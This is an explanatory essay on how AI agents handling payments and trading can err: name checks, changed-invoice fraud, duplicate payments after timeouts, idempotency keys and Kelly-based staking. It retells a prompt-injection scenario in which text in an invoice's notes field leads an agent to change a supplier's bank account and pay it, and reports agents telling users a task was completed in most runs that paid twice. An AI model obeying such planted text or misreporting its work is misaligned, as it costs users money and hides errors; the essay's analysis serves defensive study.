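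Name matching is the cheapest way for an agent to avoid payment errors. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a euro transfer, at no added cost. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the two match, and the payee's bank answers "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible". After a close match, the payer sees the name that belongs to the account.

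Many honest payments still fail the check. According to ABBL's *Verification of Payee* (2025), early results in Luxembourg were 60% matches, 19% close matches, 14% no matches and 7% "verification not possible". Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports a similar rate for France, where 80% of 180 million transactions gave a full or partial match in the first month. One reason for the failures is that banks have no uniform way to handle typing errors or variations in company names (Euro Banking Association, *Verification of Payee*), so a payment to a genuine company can fail over a trivial difference.

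A "no match" is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. If 1% of payments were going to the wrong account, as in the example, about 13 of every 14 "no match" results would be false alarms, even if every one of those misdirected payments produced a "no match". An agent that refused to pay after each "no match" would leave many genuine invoices unpaid.

It makes more sense to call only when a name check fails. If a call costs $15 and 14% of payments need one, the average cost is $2.10 per payment. If the name check and follow-up call together stopped as many errors as the $15 check in the example, they would be worth using for payments above about $276.

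There is some evidence that name checks work. In the United Kingdom, which introduced a similar service in 2020, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) found fewer accidentally misdirected payments and some evidence of less fraud. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports a survey in which 68% of Latvians had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers. That probably overstates the effect, since people may think a warning prevented an incorrect transfer when they had only misspelled the name.

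Many business payments skip name matching because businesses often send banks many payments in one file and may opt out of the check for that file. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee* gives opt-out rates for January 2026 of 80% for ordinary transfers and 67% for instant ones. Other firms run the check but stop few payments because of it. The payments company Convera automatically proceeds with a payment after a match, a close match or a "verification not possible", according to its own *Verification of Payee*. That rule would let 86% of payments through without a pause if the results matched Luxembourg's.

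An AI agent could also defeat the check by accident. If it is instructed to get a match, it can copy the name the bank shows after a close match and submit the payment again. The second check will succeed, but it only compares the account holder's name with itself, so it doesn't show that the account belongs to the intended payee.

Call-backs, in which somebody phones the payee to confirm the account number, are slower and depend less on spelling. EBS's *Verification of Payee* advises customers to use a number they trust and to avoid numbers in emails and texts, which criminals can fake. The main cost is staff time. At $60 an hour, $15 covers 15 minutes, which is about right for a call that someone answers, but three unanswered calls would cost more. There seem to be no published error rates for call-backs.

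Who sets up the call matters a great deal. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and approved 15 transfers worth about $25 million. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* retells the case. Calling the finance chief's usual number might have stopped the transfers.

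A test payment is a small transfer, perhaps $1, that the agent sends before the rest. If the supplier confirms that it has arrived, the agent sends the remaining $9,999 to the same saved details. The test works well against mistyped digits, because the real supplier will report that nothing came. It also limits the loss from an irrevocable mistake. However, the agent pays a second transfer fee and must wait for the confirmation, which may take too long for a bill due today.

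### Invoices with changed bank details

All these checks are weaker against fraud, because a criminal can prepare for them. In changed-invoice fraud, a criminal sends a convincing invoice in a real supplier's name but with a different bank account, or an email saying the supplier has changed banks. Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026) reports that business email compromise, the wider group of frauds that includes this one, cost Americans $3.05 billion in 2025. CyberScoop reports that most of that fraud used wire transfers, which are hard to reverse.

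Latvijas Banka says name matching can stop a fraud in which the criminal keeps the supplier's name and replaces only the account number. A criminal can evade the check by changing the name too, for instance with a note asking customers to pay a "billing partner", or by opening an account under a very similar name. The usual advice to enter the exact name that the payee provides doesn't help in these cases, because the criminal has provided the name.

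The forged invoice can also carry a forged phone number. An agent that takes the supplier's number from the most recent correspondence will then call the criminal, who will confirm the details. A test payment works only if the supplier confirms it through a channel the criminal doesn't control. If the agent asks for confirmation by replying to the email, the criminal, who received the dollar, will say that it arrived.

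The 0.05% in the example may be a fair guess for typing errors, which don't adapt to the check. For fraud, the error rate after a check depends on how much effort the criminal has made, which probably increases with the size of the payment. An agent should therefore be cautious about applying an error rate from $200 invoices to one for $200,000.

Agents also create a way to commit this fraud without deceiving any person. Eftsure, which sells payment verification to businesses, describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices from a shared mailbox. One invoice looks normal, but the agent reads text in its notes field as an instruction to update the supplier's bank account. The agent has permission to make the change, so it does, and then pays the new account. Eftsure bases the scenario on reports of similar attacks on coding agents. Manifund's *Benchmarking for AI safety when spending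 human money* proposes a set of tests that includes a simpler trap, in which a freelancer marks their own invoice "approved" and the agent pays without asking the user.

In both cases the agent takes its evidence from the party that wants the money. Eftsure recommends independent confirmation whenever anyone adds a payee or changes a payee's bank details, whether the request comes from a person, an email or an agent. It also recommends keeping the check outside the agent, so that a manipulated agent can't approve its own payment. Eftsure has a commercial interest in this advice, but the arithmetic supports it. Before any check, errors are likely to be most common in new and changed details, and a check that the agent can't influence is less likely to fail for the same reason as the agent.

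### When a payment request times out

An agent with the right account number can still pay it twice. Payment software sends a request over a network and waits a limited time for a reply. If none comes, the request *times out*. The payment may never have started, may still be in progress, or may have gone through with only the reply lost.

After a timeout, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through, so it doesn't know which state to replan from. If it assumes the payment failed, the shortest plan is to send it again. If that assumption is wrong, the supplier ends up with $20,000. An honest supplier will probably return the extra $10,000, but that may take days, and if the user set a firm limit of $10,000, the agent has already broken it.

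In the invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the first payment went through or still will, and that suppliers return on average 90% of the money from duplicate payments. Sending the payment again then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $100. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome ignores this loss, even though a $15 phone call might prevent it.

The obvious precaution is a *status query*, which means looking up the payment before sending it again. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, set out a procedure that works roughly like this for a payment:

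1. The agent sends the payment with a reference, such as the invoice number.
2. If the request times out, the agent waits a little and looks for a payment with that reference.
3. If the payment is there, the agent stops.
4. If the payment is definitely not there, the agent sends it again.
5. If the answer is unclear, the agent waits and looks again.

In simulated office tasks, this procedure, combined with idempotency keys (explained below), greatly reduced duplicate actions while tasks succeeded at a similar rate. As printed, however, the procedure reports failure when the permitted attempts run out, even if the last lookup was unclear or the agent has just resent the payment. A program that relies on that report may pay again.

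A status query works if the payment has finished or failed for good, but it can go wrong while the payment is still in progress. Suppose the agent sends a payment at 12:00:00 and the request times out at 12:00:30. At 12:00:40 the agent looks up the payment, finds nothing and sends it again. The second payment goes through at once, and the first also goes through at 12:01:30.

Checking a payment's status more carefully is not enough to guarantee that an agent pays exactly once. Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by comparing a situation where the first payment is lost with one where it is delayed. Until the delayed payment shows up, every lookup gives the same answer in both. To be sure of finishing the job in the first situation, the agent must eventually send the payment again. If the delay in the second lasts longer than that, the agent has seen the same evidence,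 so it sends the payment again there too and pays twice. Status queries alone are safe only if there is a known limit on how long a payment can take and the agent waits that long before its final check.

Li also measured how often this happens in 25,930 test runs on simulated services for billing, email, social media posts and similar tasks. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked first, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the action was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%, and Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the action in 68% of runs.

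In 123 runs, the agent waited at least a minute before trying again, but all 123 ended in a duplicate. The action took 90 seconds to happen and, in nearly all of these runs, another two or three minutes to appear in the service's records. The agents allowed only for the delay in the records.

Waiting works if the agent knows how long the delay can last. With the 90-second delay, a rule that waited two minutes plus any delay in the records gave the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even allowing an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes. The strongest models also did worse with an unreliable lookup than with none. They produced duplicates in 28% to 31% of runs when they could look for themselves, compared with 13% when the service offered no way to check, in which case they usually asked a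 human.

### Idempotency keys and their limits

Payment providers have a better remedy. An *idempotency key* is a label that the payer's software attaches to a request, so that the provider can recognise a repeat and count it only once. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explain how this works at Stripe, a large payment processor:

1. The agent creates a unique key for the payment and saves it before sending anything.
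2. It sends the payment with the key, and the request times out.
3. It sends the same payment again with the same key.
4. If the first request never arrived, Stripe makes the payment now. If the first request went through, Stripe sends back the saved result and makes no second payment. If the first request is still running, Stripe returns an error, and the agent waits and tries again with the same key.

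The agent doesn't need to find out which of these happened, because it follows the same steps in every case and pays only once. The key costs almost nothing, so using one makes sense even for a $5 payment, with no need to calculate a break-even amount.

According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), resending a request is justified when either a key guarantees that a repeat has no further effect, or the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. The table follows the paper's, with a row added for the status query.

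| What the agent does after a timeout | First payment failed for good | First payment still in progress | First payment went through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it again with the same key | Paid once | Paid once | Paid once |
| Sends it again with a new key or none | Paid once | Paid twice | Paid twice |
| Looks it up, then sends it again if nothing appears | Paid once | Usually paid twice | Paid once if the records are up to date, otherwise twice |
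| Does nothing | Not paid | Paid once | Paid once |

Some of Li's simulated services, including billing, accepted keys from the start. The strongest models attached one 98% of the time without being told to, and on these services they produced duplicates in only 1.5% of the runs where a fault could cause one. The 56% figure mostly reflects services that did not accept keys. An agent that pays through an interface like Stripe's is therefore much better able to avoid duplicate payments than one that fills in a form on a bank's website, where it may have no key to send.

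Keys can also prevent duplicates that an agent can't otherwise avoid. Sometimes the network delivers one request twice, and the agent sees nothing unusual. When not every service offered keys, the strongest and weakest models in Li's main comparison all produced duplicates in 74% or 75% of such runs, because they could do nothing afterwards to help. In a follow-up with four of the models, offering keys on every service cut the rate from 74% to 7%, and software that attached the keys automatically cut it to zero.

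One limit of this protection is that keys expire. Stripe keeps a key for at least 24 hours in the older version of its interface and allows 30 days in the newer one, while keys at Lead Bank last 48 hours. After a provider deletes a key, it treats a request with that key as new. An agent that times out at 5 p.m. on Friday and tries again at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later, could therefore pay twice even with the correct key. Stripe advises users to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened, contacting support if necessary.

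The agent also has to send the same request when it retries with the same key. If it changes the amount or rewrites the description, Stripe returns an error. The agent may then create a new key, which can start a second payment. It may do the same after a server error. Stripe saves some of these errors and returns them again for the same key, even though the payment may have gone through. The agent then has to look up the payment or wait for a notification from Stripe.

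The agent also has to keep track of its key. In Li's tests, none of the 432 repeats with the original key caused a duplicate payment. But when the first attempt had no key, 68% of repeats caused one, and both repeats with a newly made-up key led to duplicates. A crash can also lead to a duplicate if the key was only in the agent's working memory. Stripe recommends storing the key or basing it on something permanent, such as a shopping cart ID. For a supplier's bill, the agent could use the invoice number.

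Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues suggest a formula that is riskier because it builds the key partly from the time of the request. If the agent restarts and recalculates the key an hour later, it may get a different one.

A model may not use the right key even when it has been given it. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and clear rules, then added a line with a second, invalid key. When the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", Luna used the right key in 39 of 40 trials. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in only 10 trials, used the wrong one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The trials used software tasks and switched off the models' reasoning, so the rates may not carry over to payments. But an agent's working notes could easily contain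 keys from other payments, so it is safer to have ordinary software attach the key than to let the model choose it.

An idempotency key prevents duplicates of one payment with one provider. If a card payment times out and the agent switches to a bank transfer, the bank has no record of the first attempt, so both payments may go through. A key also doesn't protect against a wrong account number, because it only prevents the money from being sent to that account twice.

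When these protections fail, the agent may not tell the user. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate. A user who reads only that report has no reason to look for a second payment, but the time limits for recovering the money run whether or not the user notices the duplicate.

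## When is ruin in trading avoidable?

A payment to the wrong account can cost at most the amount sent plus some fees, but a trading agent risks the same capital repeatedly, so it can lose all of it through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable.

*Ruin* means losing so much capital that the agent can no longer continue or reach its goal, which can happen well before the account is empty. Suppose an agent has $1,000 on an exchange where the smallest trade is $10, and the user has told it to stop for good if the account falls to $800. The agent could still place trades until it had less than $10, but under the user's rule it is ruined at $800, with most of the money left.

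If an agent always stakes the same share of its current capital and money is infinitely divisible, its capital never reaches exactly zero. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, therefore also counts it as ruin if capital is practically certain to fall below any positive amount, however small.

### Leverage, margin and forced sales

Leverage means trading with borrowed money. If an agent with $10,000 borrows another $10,000 and buys $20,000 of shares, its leverage is 2, and a 1% change in the share price changes its capital by 2%.

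Lenders protect themselves with *margin* rules, which set how much of a trader's own money must back a position. Under the rules Thorp gives for one company's account in 1997, the company could borrow at most 50% of the shares' purchase price. If its own stake later fell below 30% of the shares' value, it had to sell shares until the stake was back at 30%.

Under these rules, the agent with $20,000 of shares reaches the 30% line after a price fall of about 29%. If the price falls by 35%, the shares are worth $13,000, and the agent's own part is $3,000, or 23%. It must sell $3,000 of shares to repay part of the loan, leaving it with $10,000 of shares and $7,000 of debt. It still has an account and a position. But if the price then returns to where it started, the agent ends up with only about $8,400, because the forced sale made part of its loss permanent. Someone who had bought $10,000 of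 shares without borrowing would have the full $10,000 again.

Crypto exchanges often close the whole position instead, which traders call *liquidation*. Its effect depends on how much of the account serves as security. With *isolated margin*, the trader sets aside a fixed amount for one position, while with *cross margin* the whole account backs the position.

Suppose an agent with $10,000 opens a $20,000 position. If it sets aside $2,000 as isolated margin, a price fall of about 10% liquidates the position and leaves $8,000. With cross margin, the position lasts until the price has fallen by nearly 50%, but liquidation then empties the account. (Exchanges usually liquidate a little before the margin runs out.) Isolated margin therefore makes liquidation more frequent but less serious. It protects the agent only if the agent changes its behaviour afterwards. An agent that reopens the same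 position each time can lose the whole account in five liquidations.

### The Kelly fraction

An agent can be ruined without leverage. Suppose it can repeat an even-odds bet as often as it likes and wins 60% of the time. Each win pays as much as the stake.

An agent that plans around the most likely outcome treats a bet with a 60% chance of winning as a certain win. It assumes each dollar staked becomes two, so its best plan is to stake everything every time, and it expects $1,000 to become $1,024,000 after ten bets. But the chance of winning all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. In the other 99.4% of cases, the agent loses everything and replanning can't help because it has no money left to stake.

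Knowing the odds does not prevent this by itself. An agent that maximises its expected capital also stakes everything, because each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. After ten bets its expected capital is $6,192, but this comes from a 0.6% chance of $1,024,000 and a 99.4% chance of zero. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, pointed out that a gambler who kept staking everything would go broke with probability one, and proposed maximising the growth rate of capital instead.

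Suppose the agent stakes a fraction *f* of its current capital on every bet. A win multiplies its capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After *n* bets with *W* wins and *L* losses, its capital has grown by a factor of

(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

The order of the wins and losses makes no difference. Taking the logarithm and dividing by *n* gives the average growth per bet:

(W/n) ln(1 + f) + (L/n) ln(1 − f).

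Over many bets the share of wins, W/n, settles down to the probability of winning, *p*, and the share of losses to q = 1 − p. The long-run growth rate is therefore

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f).

This curve rises to a single peak and then falls. At the peak its slope is zero, so p/(1 + f) = q/(1 − f), and since p + q = 1, this simplifies to

f = p − q.

This is the *Kelly fraction*, which for the 60% bet is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of capital. The growth rate is then 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.020, so capital grows by about 2% per bet and doubles roughly every 34 bets. If a win pays *b* dollars for each dollar staked, the same steps give a fraction of (bp − q)/b.

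Larger stakes do harm because gains and losses multiply. One win and one loss together multiply capital by (1 + f)(1 − f) = 1 − f², so the agent loses 4% of its capital over the pair at a stake of 20%, and 16% at 40%. Wins outnumber losses three to two, which more than offsets this loss at 20% but not quite at 40%, where the growth rate is −0.0024.

The growth rate reaches zero when the agent stakes about 38.9% of its capital. Thorp explains that if the agent always stakes less than this fraction, its capital almost surely grows without limit, and if it always stakes more, its capital almost surely shrinks towards zero. After 100 bets at 40%, $1,000 becomes $2.2 million on average, because a few very lucky runs end with enormous sums. But a typical run, with 60 wins, ends with $783.

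### When the estimate is wrong

These calculations assume that the agent knows its chance of winning. The table shows what $1,000 becomes after 100 bets in a typical run, which means 60 wins if the true chance is 60% and 52 if it is 52%.

| Stake, as a share of current capital | Capital if the true chance is 60% | Capital if the true chance is 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $2,055 | $1,083 |
| 10% | $4,500 | $904 |
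| 20% | $7,490 | $292 |
| 40% | $783 | less than $1 |
| 100% | $0 | $0 |

If the true chance is 52%, the bet is still favourable, and the right stake is 4% of capital. An agent that believes the chance is 60% and stakes 20% ruins itself, losing about 1.2% of its capital per bet in the long run.

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a test in which AI agents bet on football, give a formula that explains this. The growth rate of an agent that sizes its bets by the Kelly rule is

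D(truth, odds) − D(truth, belief),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The agent makes money in the long run only if its beliefs are closer to the truth than the probabilities implied by the odds. Even odds imply 50%, which is two percentage points from the true 52%, while the agent's belief of 60% is eight points away. The formula gives 0.0008 − 0.0131 = −0.0123, the same loss of about 1.2% per bet. The agent would have to estimate a probability better than the market does, and being right about which side to bet on is not enough.

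A mistake of this size is easy to make. If an agent tests a strategy with a true 52% chance of winning on 100 past bets, it will see 60 or more wins about 7% of the time. If it tests twenty such strategies on separate data, the chance that at least one looks this good is about three in four, and the agent will choose that one. Thorp names this kind of data mining as one reason traders overestimate their advantage. Another is that a profitable method attracts other people's money, which reduces the profit.

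Staking too little does much less harm than staking too much. If the true chance is 60%, an agent that stakes 10% instead of 20% still gets about three quarters of the maximum growth rate. Many gamblers and investors therefore stake a fixed part of the Kelly fraction, a practice called *fractional Kelly*. Half Kelly is a common choice. If the agent's advantage is only half of what it thinks, so that it wins 55% of the time, a 10% stake is exactly right, while a 20% stake produces no growth. But if the estimate is further off and the agent wins only 52% of the time, even the 10% stake slowly loses money.

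### How far capital can fall

Kelly betting can be very uncomfortable even when the estimate is correct. Thorp gives a simple formula for the chance that capital ever falls to a fraction *x* of its starting value. For an agent that stakes *c* times the Kelly fraction, with *c* between 0 and 2, it is

x^(2/c − 1).

The chance of ever falling to a fraction *x* of the starting capital is *x* with full Kelly (c = 1) and *x*³ with half Kelly (c = ½). The chance of losing half the starting capital at some point is therefore 50% with full Kelly and 12.5% with half Kelly. The chance of falling to a tenth of it is 10% with full Kelly and 0.1% with half Kelly.

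The formula assumes that prices move without jumps, that the agent adjusts its position continuously and at no cost, that cash earns no interest, that the agent's estimate of its advantage is correct, and that it keeps trading forever. The formula is a good approximation for separate bets like the 60% one. It is probably too optimistic for real markets, because price jumps and wrong estimates both make large losses more likely.

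A loss limit makes the right stake much smaller. Under the rule that ends the mandate at $800, x is 0.8 for an agent that starts with $1,000. A full Kelly agent then has an 80% chance of ruin, and a half Kelly agent has a 51% chance. To reduce the chance to 5%, the agent must stake about 14% of the Kelly fraction, or 2.8% of its capital per bet, which lowers its growth rate to about a quarter of the maximum.

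Many limits measure losses from the account's highest value so far. Each new high resets that starting point, so the formula implies that an agent that keeps betting forever will eventually hit the limit, whatever fraction it stakes. Smaller stakes only delay this. A user who sets such a limit should expect it to end the agent's mandate at some point, even if the strategy is sound.

*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) uses a simulation to show how widely results can vary. The gambler starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, with an average profit of 14% of the stake on each. Over 1,000 runs, median final wealth was 17,269 with full Kelly and 8,043 with half Kelly. Full Kelly finished above the starting 1,000 in 870 runs, and half Kelly did so in 954. The worst full Kelly run ended with 18, even though every bet was favourable and the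 gambler never borrowed.

### The dispute over Kelly's rule

Kelly's rule has had prominent supporters and one prominent critic, the economist Paul Samuelson. Both sides mostly agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether it implies that an investor should follow the rule.

In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), the statistician Leo Breiman made Kelly's argument more rigorous. He proved that, as the number of bets goes to infinity, a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of capital becomes infinitely richer than one who follows a substantially different strategy. The same gambler also needs the least time, on average, to reach a target as the size of the target goes to infinity.

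Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, accepted that the Kelly investor almost certainly ends up richer if the game is long enough. But he rejected the conclusion people drew from this, that the strategy is better for everyone, because people differ in how much they mind the small chance of ending up much poorer.

Economists describe such attitudes with a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. For example, a cautious investor might have a utility of −1/W, where W is wealth. Losing half their capital would then be as bad as gaining unlimited wealth would be good. On the 60% bet, this investor maximises expected utility by staking about 10.1% of their capital, roughly half the Kelly stake.

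At the full Kelly stake of 20%, a win divides 1/W by 1.2 and a loss divides it by 0.8. On average, each bet multiplies 1/W by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, so its expected value never changes. However many bets they make, this investor considers full Kelly no better than not betting, even though their capital almost certainly becomes enormous over many bets. The rare runs of bad luck raise the average of 1/W enough to cancel out all the gains. The argument that Kelly is right "in the long run" therefore doesn't apply to this investor.

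*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) shows more generally that, for a widely used family of utility functions, a long-term investor behaves like a Kelly bettor who has adopted the wrong odds. The cautious investor's 10.1% is the Kelly fraction for a bet that wins 55% of the time. A bet that wins 60% of the time produces so few wins in fewer than one in a thousand runs of 1,000 bets, yet this unlikely case determines the stake. An investor who wants the most money on average behaves as if every bet will win. Planning around the most likely outcome rests on the same assumption, but this investor knows it is almost certainly false and stakes everything on the tiny chance that it comes true.

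Kelly's rule is a kind of planning around the typical case. It fully accounts for the chance of losing any single bet but leaves out the possibility that the share of wins over the whole period will be unusual. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether an investor should care about such remote possibilities.

Kelly anticipated part of the objection. He wrote that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke against having a fortune. He used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, and he said the choice had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He also required that the gambler can reinvest profits and vary the stakes. Someone who can bet only one dollar a week and can't reinvest should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. An agent that receives $100 each month and can't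 reinvest its profits can lose it all without being ruined, because it can start again the next month.

Replying to Samuelson, Thorp (1971) agreed in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* that the universal claim was false. He presented the rule as a recipe for investors who want the fastest growth, a group he thought included many investors but not all. Zambrano (2014) recounts that Samuelson answered such arguments in 1979 with a two-page paper in words of one syllable and later called the Kelly criterion a "complete swindle". Samuelson begins the paper, reprinted in a later book as *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big though years* (2011), by conceding that the Kelly investor will very probably win in a long enough contest.

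How long a full Kelly bettor must play to be confident of beating a half Kelly bettor depends on the bet, and many users will want their money back before then. After 100 rounds of the 60% bet, the full Kelly bettor is ahead about 70% of the time. Raising this to 98% takes about 1,550 rounds. In Thorp's example of a bet that wins 51% of the time, the same confidence requires about 160,000 rounds. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise finds that the wait can be very long for risky investments, though a moderate number of plays is enough when the risk is low.

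Samuelson's argument is a good reason not to make full Kelly an agent's default, since the agent would have to ask how much its user minds a large loss. The argument gives much less support to staking more than the Kelly fraction. Any stake between 20% and 38.9% on the 60% bet has the same long-run growth rate as some stake below 20%, but with larger swings. Only a user with an unusual appetite for a small chance of great wealth would choose the larger stake. There is reason to stay at or below the Kelly fraction if the user is cautious or wants growth, or if the agent's estimates are uncertain.

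### Price gaps, failed exchanges and compulsory trades

Ruin from an oversized stake fits the planning researchers' definition of a non-trivially avoidable dead end. An agent can try to double its money by staking everything on one bet or by staking 20% many times, but staking everything carries a much higher risk of losing it all. Ruin from too much leverage is usually avoidable in the same sense. Ziemba notes that a Kelly bettor who doesn't borrow can't go bankrupt if money is divisible, while one who borrows can lose more than they have.

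Other risks are only partly under the agent's control. Prices sometimes drop sharply without any trading in between, so nobody can sell on the way down. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by almost 23%. An investor who held those shares with a leverage of 2 lost about 45% of their capital, and one with a leverage of 5 lost all of it and owed money.

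Even Kelly's formula is dangerous if the agent leaves such jumps out of its model. Thorp uses the example of shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, with an expected return of 20% a year, a standard deviation of 15% and an interest rate of 6%. If prices move smoothly, the ideal leverage is 6.22. With $10,000 of capital, the investor would hold $62,200 of shares and owe $52,200. A one-day fall of 23% would leave the shares worth about $47,900, which is $4,300 less than the debt. Thorp calls this leverage inadvisable for that reason. If the model included a 23% fall, the formula would exclude any leverage above about 4.3, because the fall would then wipe out the investor's capital. The formula maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no possible gain could make up for that loss. An agent that leaves the fall out of its model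 makes the same mistake as one that plans around the most likely outcome.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading agents, lists stop-loss limits among the usual methods of controlling risk. A stop-loss is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. It works if the price passes through that level gradually. If shares close at $100 and open the next morning at $60, a stop-loss at $90 typically sells at about $60.

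An agent that buys shares with its own money can't lose more than it paid for them, so a gap can empty its account only if it has put everything into them. It can still break a loss limit. If it starts with $1,000 and its mandate ends at $800, it reaches the limit when a $200 holding becomes worthless overnight. Selling short is riskier because the agent borrows shares, sells them and must later buy them back at a price that has no upper limit. An agent with $10,000 that sells $5,000 of shares short loses everything if the price triples overnight. Selling only $2,500 short makes ruin less likely but still possible, since the price would have to rise to five times its old level.

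When an exchange fails, the size of the agent's bets may not matter. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the Kelly rule holds back 80% of capital, but the agent can lose that too if it sits in the same exchange account. Suppose an exchange has a 1% chance each year of collapsing and returning nothing. An agent that keeps all its capital there for ten years has a 9.6% chance of ruin from this cause alone, however carefully it trades. Keeping half the money in a bank limits the loss to half. Splitting the money between two exchanges also helps, but less so if the same market crash could bring down both. Avoiding this kind of ruin therefore depends on where the money is kept, which the agent may not control.

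Some agents also have to trade when they would rather not. Blackjack players have a similar problem because they often have to make small "waiting bets" on bad hands to keep their seat for the good ones. In Thorp's simplified example, half the hands win 51% of the time and half win 49%. A player who can sit out the bad hands should stake 2% of their bankroll on the good ones. If the player must bet a third as much on the bad hands, the best stake on the good ones drops to 1.2%. If the bets must be equal, the player's advantage disappears, and the best stake is zero.

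KellyBench has a mild rule of this kind, which requires at least one bet per matchday but allows bets of a penny. A high minimum is much more harmful. If an agent with $1,000 must keep placing $10 bets at even odds and wins only 48% of them, it is certain to run out of money, after 2,500 bets on average. Halving the minimum to $5 would only double that average to 5,000 bets. If the agent has no good bets between the required ones, its only way to avoid ruin is to refuse the task.

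## Can planning for the most likely outcome fail in trading without ruin?

An agent that can't go broke can still lose money steadily by ignoring unlikely outcomes. The three conditions in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* don't cover this case because they concern the chance of reaching a goal. A trader usually wants as much money as possible, so an outcome can matter just because it makes the trader poorer.

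### Three bets that can't ruin the agent

In the invented bets below, an agent has $100,000 and faces each bet up to 100 times. Even if every bet went as badly as possible, the agent would still have nearly $70,000.

The first bet costs $1. The agent has a 30% chance of getting its dollar back plus $3, and otherwise it loses the dollar. The average profit is 0.3 × $3 − 0.7 × $1 = $0.20. The most likely result is a loss, so an agent that plans around the most likely outcome refuses the bet.

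The second bet has a 99% chance of gaining $1 and a 1% chance of losing $150. It loses 51 cents on average, but the planner treats the $1 gain as certain and accepts the bet.

The third is a *hedge*, a trade that makes money when another position loses money. The agent holds something with a 1% chance of losing $150, and for $1 it can buy a contract that pays $150 if that happens. The contract pays $1.50 on average, but the planner assumes the loss won't occur, so it doesn't buy the contract.

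| Choice | Most likely result | Average result | Most-likely-outcome planning | Choice with the better average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake $1 for a 30% chance of winning $3 | Lose $1 | Gain $0.20 | Refuse | Accept |
| 99% chance of $1, 1% chance of losing $150 | Gain $1 | Lose $0.51 | Accept | Refuse |
| Pay $1 to cover a 1% chance of losing $150 | Lose $1 | Gain $0.50 | Refuse | Accept |

Replanning doesn't help with any of these. After a $150 loss, the agent plans from its new balance but leaves out the same 1% and accepts the same bet. Treating every outcome as a separate action doesn't help either. An agent that plans this way would accept the first bet because it plans as if it could choose to win, but it would buy any lottery ticket for the same reason.

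As with unchecked payments, an agent learns slowly from experience. The second bet would be fair if the chance of the big loss were 1 in 151, or 0.66%. An agent would need records of roughly 3,500 trades to reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.66% chance.

The answer also depends on what counts as one action. A single $1 bet with a 30% chance of winning will probably lose, but an agent that makes 100 of these bets ends up ahead about 84% of the time. A planner would therefore refuse the bets if offered them one at a time, but accept them if "make 100 bets" were a single action.

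Real hedges are rarely this cheap, because the seller wants a profit. If the contract cost $2, buying it would lose 50 cents on average, so only an agent whose user minds large losses would have a reason to buy it. An agent that plans for the most likely outcome would refuse the hedge at $2, $1 or even one cent, whether or not its user minds large losses.

### When half a trade goes through

Some trades make money only if two orders both succeed. In a prediction market, people can trade YES tokens, which pay $1 each if an event happens, and NO tokens, which pay $1 each if it doesn't. Say an agent finds YES at 48 cents on one exchange and NO at 49 cents on another. A thousand of each cost $970 in total and pay $1,000 whether or not the event happens, provided both exchanges settle the question the same way.

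The plan assumes that both orders *fill*, meaning someone takes the other side. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a test in which language models turn trading ideas into programs, warns that a combined price below $1 doesn't guarantee this. Traders can mark an order "fill or kill", so it either fills completely at once or lapses, but the instruction applies to each order separately.

If the YES order fills and the NO order doesn't, the agent holds 1,000 YES tokens and a bet it never wanted. Replanning can often repair this:

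- If NO is still on sale at 51 cents, the agent buys it and makes $10 instead of $30.
- If NO now costs 54 cents but the agent can sell its YES tokens for 47, it sells them and loses $10.
- If news has pushed NO up to 61 cents and YES down to 38, finishing the trade loses $90 and selling loses $100.

Replanning works well when the missing half is still available near its old price, or when the agent can sell the half it has for about what it paid. It works badly when the price has jumped, which is a common reason for an order to fail. The order that does fill is also likely to be for a token that is losing value, since that is when people are most willing to sell it.

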